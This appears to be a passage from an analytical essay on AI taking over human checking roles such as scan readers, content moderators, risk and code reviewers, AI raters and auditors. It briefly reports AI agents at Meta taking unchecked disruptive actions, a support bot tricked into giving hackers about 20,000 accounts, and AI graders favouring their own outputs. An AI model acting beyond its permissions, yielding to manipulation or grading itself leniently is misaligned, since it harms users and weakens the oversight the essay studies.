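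Robodebt gives this some support. The government handed the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) considered thousands of documents from the Royal Commission when it investigated the conduct of people referred to it. But those documents were mostly written by officials to one another, and a department that runs on AI would produce fewer memos in which someone worries about the law. The Royal Commission also needed 115 witnesses to explain the documents it had.

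A log helps only if somebody outside can read it. Forethought points out that governments often forbid AI companies to keep any data from government work, that much of this work is secret, and that legislatures often lack the access or staff to look into it. A person who is troubled by an order can go to a journalist the same week, but records come out only after someone with the power to demand them does so. In Australia, the inquiry began in August 2022, nearly three years after the scheme stopped.

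## Which oversight roles AI takes over first

Organisations also pay some people only to check. A second doctor reads a scan, a moderator decides whether a video stays online, and an engineer approves a colleague's code. These roles are easier to forecast than the watching that clerks and tram conductors do, because organisations list them as jobs and know what they cost. By late 2026 AI had taken over part of the work in all of them. The evidence that it does the work well ranges from a trial with more than 100,000 participants to a company's own claim.

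### The second reader of a breast scan

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every breast-screening scan, because a second reader catches cancers that the first misses. Several countries have too few breast radiologists to do this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

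Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI program first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read each scan with a low or medium score, and two read each scan with a high score. The program also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists normally read each scan, so 100 women need 200 readings, and a 44 per cent cut leaves 112. A radiologist still read every scan at least once, so only about 12 of the 100 women had a second reading. The program had taken over nearly nine-tenths of the second reader's work.

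| | AI sorts the scans | Two radiologists read every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, because they include the cancers that the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gave the final figures in January 2026. The trial was designed to show only that the AI group would not have over 20 per cent more interval cancers than the other group. The best estimate was 12 per cent fewer, with a plausible range from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. AI-supported reading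 therefore stayed within the limit, but the 12 per cent fall could be chance, so Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", slightly overstates the result.

The share of cancers caught rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, which is unlikely to be chance. Most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up in the following two years. The other extra cancers might have surfaced later or never caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more hopeful view because most of the additional tumours were small but invasive. Only a longer follow-up can settle the question.

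The researchers replaced the second reader in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes their safety check after the first 80,033 women. They then waited until every participant had been followed for two years. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in this way. The other replacements of checking roles described below have weaker evidence.

### Moderators at TikTok and Meta

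Social media companies have moved faster and published much less. In October 2024 TikTok told TBIJ (2024), a British investigative newsroom, that automated systems removed 80 per cent of the content that broke its rules. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that they removed more than 97 per cent of the 188 million videos taken down in the second quarter of 2026. If the two figures count the same thing, people's share of removals fell from a fifth to less than 3 per cent in under two years. People still removed up to 5.6 million videos that quarter, not counting those they watched and allowed. Neither the 2024 figure nor the 2026 one measures how much harmful material stayed up.

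About 400 TikTok moderators in London lost their jobs before Christmas 2025. In a statement carried by the radio station Gaydio, TikTok described the cuts as part of a global reorganisation that drew on "technological advancements". The moderators had been about to vote on forming a union, and some have taken the company to a tribunal. *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, published by their legal group, Foxglove, cites internal documents from May 2025 in which TikTok planned to keep human moderators in London until at least the end of the year because some categories needed human judgment. Foxglove is a party to the dispute, but if it describes the documents accurately, TikTok either changed its mind within a few months about what AI could do or had other reasons for the cuts.

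Part of the work has also moved to other people. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that the platforms cutting staff in Ireland and Spain are relying on AI and shifting some of the activity elsewhere. In the largest single layoff, in 2025, a contractor in Barcelona dismissed 2,062 people who had moderated content for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The contractor gave the end of its contract as the reason, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A count of moderators' lost jobs would therefore overstate what AI has replaced.

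Meta (2026) announced in March that it would reduce its use of outside moderation firms over the next few years, as AI systems proved consistently better than its existing methods. Meta said that in early tests the systems found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the human teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. People would still make the decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

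The shift has been faster than "the next few years" suggested. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that by June AI was handling half of Meta's content review, and that the company wanted 90 per cent by the end of 2026. The headline is wrong, because the target is a share of the work, not the staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target applies to specific content formats. Even so, if AI's share rises from 50 to 90 per cent and the volume stays the same, the work left for people falls by four-fifths.

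In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They said the AI removed legitimate posts, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month, though more people may have known to report takedowns.

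Meta replied that its new systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 per cent more violations. Both sides could be right. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes, 900 of them in widely spoken languages and 100 in small ones. If AI cuts mistakes in the widely spoken languages to 720 but raises them in the small ones to 150, the total falls by 13 per cent to 870, while speakers of the small languages face 50 per cent more mistakes.

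In its March announcement, Meta also launched an AI assistant that can reset users' passwords. By June, hackers had tricked the company's support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. A support worker who resets a password also judges whether the person asking owns the account. This oversight is a by-product of the task and is easy to leave out of a list of the assistant's duties.

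### Reviewers of new products

Until 2025, engineers at Meta needed approval from risk assessors to release a new feature. The assessors asked, for instance, whether it would expose private data or harm children. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

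A person would review a project if it involved new risks or if the product team asked for a review. Meta judges those teams partly on how fast they launch products. Zvika Krieger, the company's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". This part of the change has little to do with what AI can do, because even a program that read the questionnaires perfectly would leave product teams to decide whether to call in a human reviewer, and the review would delay them.

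Meta said it wanted to speed up and simplify decisions. It told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit the results, though the documents showed it was also considering automation for youth risk and AI safety. Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, disputed the reporting, telling the privacy professionals' association IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta".

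In October 2025 the company dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. In a memo quoted in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), it told staff that replacing bespoke manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had given "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The memo also said "we don't need as many roles", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

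The memo's author, Michel Protti, described the finished system in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk reviews a year. According to Protti, AI usually does a first pass, experts check its accuracy, and manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". He claims dramatically better outcomes but gives no figures. Figures would be hard to produce, because when a reviewer succeeds, a harmful feature never launches and there is nothing to count.

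The law seems to have slowed the change in one place, the European Union. Decisions about products for the EU were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, where EU platform rules apply. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to carry out privacy reviews, but the company evidently does not think a person has to do each one.

### Reviewers of code

Most software companies ask a second engineer to read a change before the author adds it to the shared program. AI has not led companies to dismiss code reviewers as such, because reviewing is one of an engineer's many tasks. But engineers now have far more code to review.

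Daily code per engineer at Anthropic has grown more than 45-fold since 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code then would now need more than 45 hours a day to read it with the same care, or about nine hours if the count exaggerates the growth fivefold. So either AI is doing most of the checking or some of the code is barely checked.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that human review was limited before AI took on more of it. The company announced a tool called Code Review in March 2026 and reported that only 16 per cent of its engineers' proposed changes had previously received substantive comments. With several AI agents examining each change, the figure rose to 54 per cent. A lack of comments doesn't necessarily mean a lack of review, since some changes need none and a careful reviewer may find nothing to say. Anthropic left final approval to a person, but that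 person may only glance at a change AI has already examined, so it is hard to establish how much code no one has properly read.

Internal documents reported by Reuters show some of the results at Meta. Changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220 per cent in a year, while changes that reached users as new or better features rose by 36 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40 per cent, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70 per cent. An internal post in April warned that unchecked AI agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

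If reviewers' total hours had stayed the same, each change would have received less than a third of its earlier attention. Yet incidents per change fell by more than half (1.4 / 3.2 = 0.44). Relative to new features, which are what users get from the code, incidents rose by about 3 per cent. Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs and moved 7,000 people into AI roles in May, so careless merging may not be the main cause of the extra incidents.

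### People who grade AI

Companies that build chatbots have relied on human raters to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The companies then train the model to produce answers like the chosen ones. AI can replace these raters more directly than other human checkers, because a chatbot can make the same comparison.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise texts using human judgements of summaries and another using an AI's judgements. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of a version without this training 73 per cent of the time, and the second model's 71 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that the AI's judgements cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones.

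The raters' jobs soon became less secure. In September 2025 *WIRED* reported that more than 200 contractors who assessed Google's AI products had lost their jobs at an outsourcing company. Documents the magazine had seen indicated that the company was using raters' work to train a system that would rate answers automatically. Many of the contractors were also in a dispute over pay and conditions, so automation may not explain the timing. That month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed about 500 generalists, roughly a third of the team that labelled its training data, and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold in subjects such as medicine and finance.

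AI now also assesses the evidence that companies publish about AI. Anthropic uses its own models to label the conversations in its Economic Index, which are too many for people to read, and to estimate Claude's share of Anthropic's research.

AI graders may share the faults of the model they grade. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. A human grader who overlooks one error in five lets 10 through. Now suppose the grader is a copy of the model and shares the fault behind 30 of the errors. It accepts all 30, and if it overlooks a fifth of the other 20, it passes 34 wrong answers. Epoch AI found that leading models preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that this is a real problem. A different company's model may be a better grader, though models trained on much the same text could still share mistakes.

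### Approvers with seconds for each case

Nominal oversight is a checking role that an organisation keeps on paper after the person in it no longer has the time, knowledge or power to stop anything.

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented case, though its software was simple. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the ProPublica reporters Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, described a system that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests that Cigna accepted for it. The system passed mismatches to a company doctor, who could sign off the rejections in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

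Many American states require a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna defended its claim-review system, saying that it sped up payment, was not AI, and denied no one care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. The rules kept doctors in their jobs, but the doctors were no longer doing the review that lawmakers intended.

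More time does not solve the problem by itself. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have seen it was wrong, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
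|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the machine's suggestions were correct. It helped only when the machine was wrong, and even the most experienced readers were then wrong more often than right. Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 experiment by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training worked through written cases. Those who saw chatbot advice containing deliberate errors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who saw advice without them.

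These experiments are consistent with MASAI. They used far more wrong suggestions than a good program makes, to see how people respond to them, while MASAI measured radiologists working with a real program. The experiments do show that a human approver adds less protection than you would expect from a diagram of the process.

People who approve an AI's work can also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations the doctors did without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before they started using AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The two groups were different patients, so the drop may have other causes. If AI use did cause it, the doctors' skill began to fade within months.

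The wholesaler could create a nominal checker without meaning to. Suppose its new program processes all 1,200 weekly invoices and one clerk has to approve each of them. Given a full week, the clerk has two minutes for each invoice. But if the manager thinks approving is light work and allows only half a day, the clerk has 12 seconds for each. If the program misreads one invoice in a hundred, about 12 a week will contain an error. The manager could test the check by adding a few false invoices each month and counting how many the clerk stops.

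### What makes a checking role go early

The cases suggest five features that make a checker easier to replace. The checker's output is a simple verdict, so a manager can compare it with a machine's. Past verdicts exist as training data. The role costs money and earns none, so cutting it looks like a pure saving. Its failures surface only after the manager has booked the saving. And no law requires a person to do the work.

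The ranking below is an inference from these features, not a measurement. A "yes" counts as one point and a "partly" as half.

| Role | Simple verdict | Past verdicts to learn from | Costs money, earns none | Failures surface late | No law requires a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters of AI answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Moderators making first decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4½ |
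| Second readers of scans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4½ |
| Product risk reviewers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
| Code reviewers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4 |
| Insurers' approving doctors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Outside auditors of AI companies | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3 |

Some of the scores are debatable. Users complain at once when a moderator wrongly deletes their posts, but a dangerous video that a moderator missed may be noticed only after someone is hurt. A bad code change may crash a service the same day or open a security hole that nobody finds for years. Insurers' doctors do not count as a pure cost, since the claims they reject save the company money.

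The features also come from the cases they rank, so a reasonable fit proves little, and some cases do not fit. Second readers score as high as moderators, but hospitals replaced them only after a trial that took almost five years from the first scan to the final results. By then TikTok had automated most of its removals. The features leave out who has to be convinced. A social media company can decide by itself that its software is good enough, whereas a screening programme has to persuade doctors, and hospitals record the cancers that turn up later, so a bad decision would eventually show.

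Tennis is a harder counter-example. Wimbledon replaced all its line judges with cameras in 2025, even though the role scores only three. The score is low because a replay shows a wrong call within seconds, and because the cameras track the ball instead of learning from old verdicts. Proofreaders' mistakes are also easy for any reader to see, yet a third of American proofreading jobs disappeared between 2019 and 2024.

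Machines can therefore replace human checkers when everyone can see that they are at least as good, as with line judges, or when outsiders can't tell whether they are, as with product risk reviewers. The second kind of replacement deserves more attention from anyone trying to predict harm, because the organization gets the savings whether or not the check still works.

Cigna's doctors show that a law can keep a person in an oversight role without ensuring that the person actually checks the decisions. European rules on online platforms go a little further by requiring qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and barring companies from deciding them by automated means alone. But the rules do not specify how long staff must spend on each complaint.

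AI can also join the human checkers without replacing any of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study, adding AI as a third reader of breast scans, after two radiologists who had not seen its results, did better than the usual arrangement. A third reader saves no labour, so hospitals short of radiologists have more reason to copy MASAI.

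### Better checks and new checkers

Some human checks were never very good. In the MASAI trial, the usual reading by two radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers found within two years. Meta says its software caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that human moderators had let through. Some of these jobs also harm the people who do them. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, described to Elton a working day of viewing terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. Software that screens most of this material first spares people from viewing it, even if it makes as many mistakes as they did.

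Automation also creates checking jobs. TikTok planned 320 new posts in Dublin alongside its cuts there, for a net loss of about 300 jobs, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The most notable new role is the outside auditor of AI companies. Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Meta had dismissed more than 100 risk staff a year earlier.

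These auditors should be harder to replace than moderators. A machine would have few past audits to learn from, and an AI company that let its own model audit it would convince nobody. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies will pay their auditors, as they do for financial audits. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors will start work without them.

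The auditors will also be short of time. At Anthropic's rate of six hours of agents' work for each employee's hour, 3,500 employees working 40 hours a week would produce about 840,000 hours of agents' work to check each week. Ten auditors working the same hours would have one hour for every 2,100 hours of it. They will have to leave most of the reading to AI and will need a way to tell when it has missed something.
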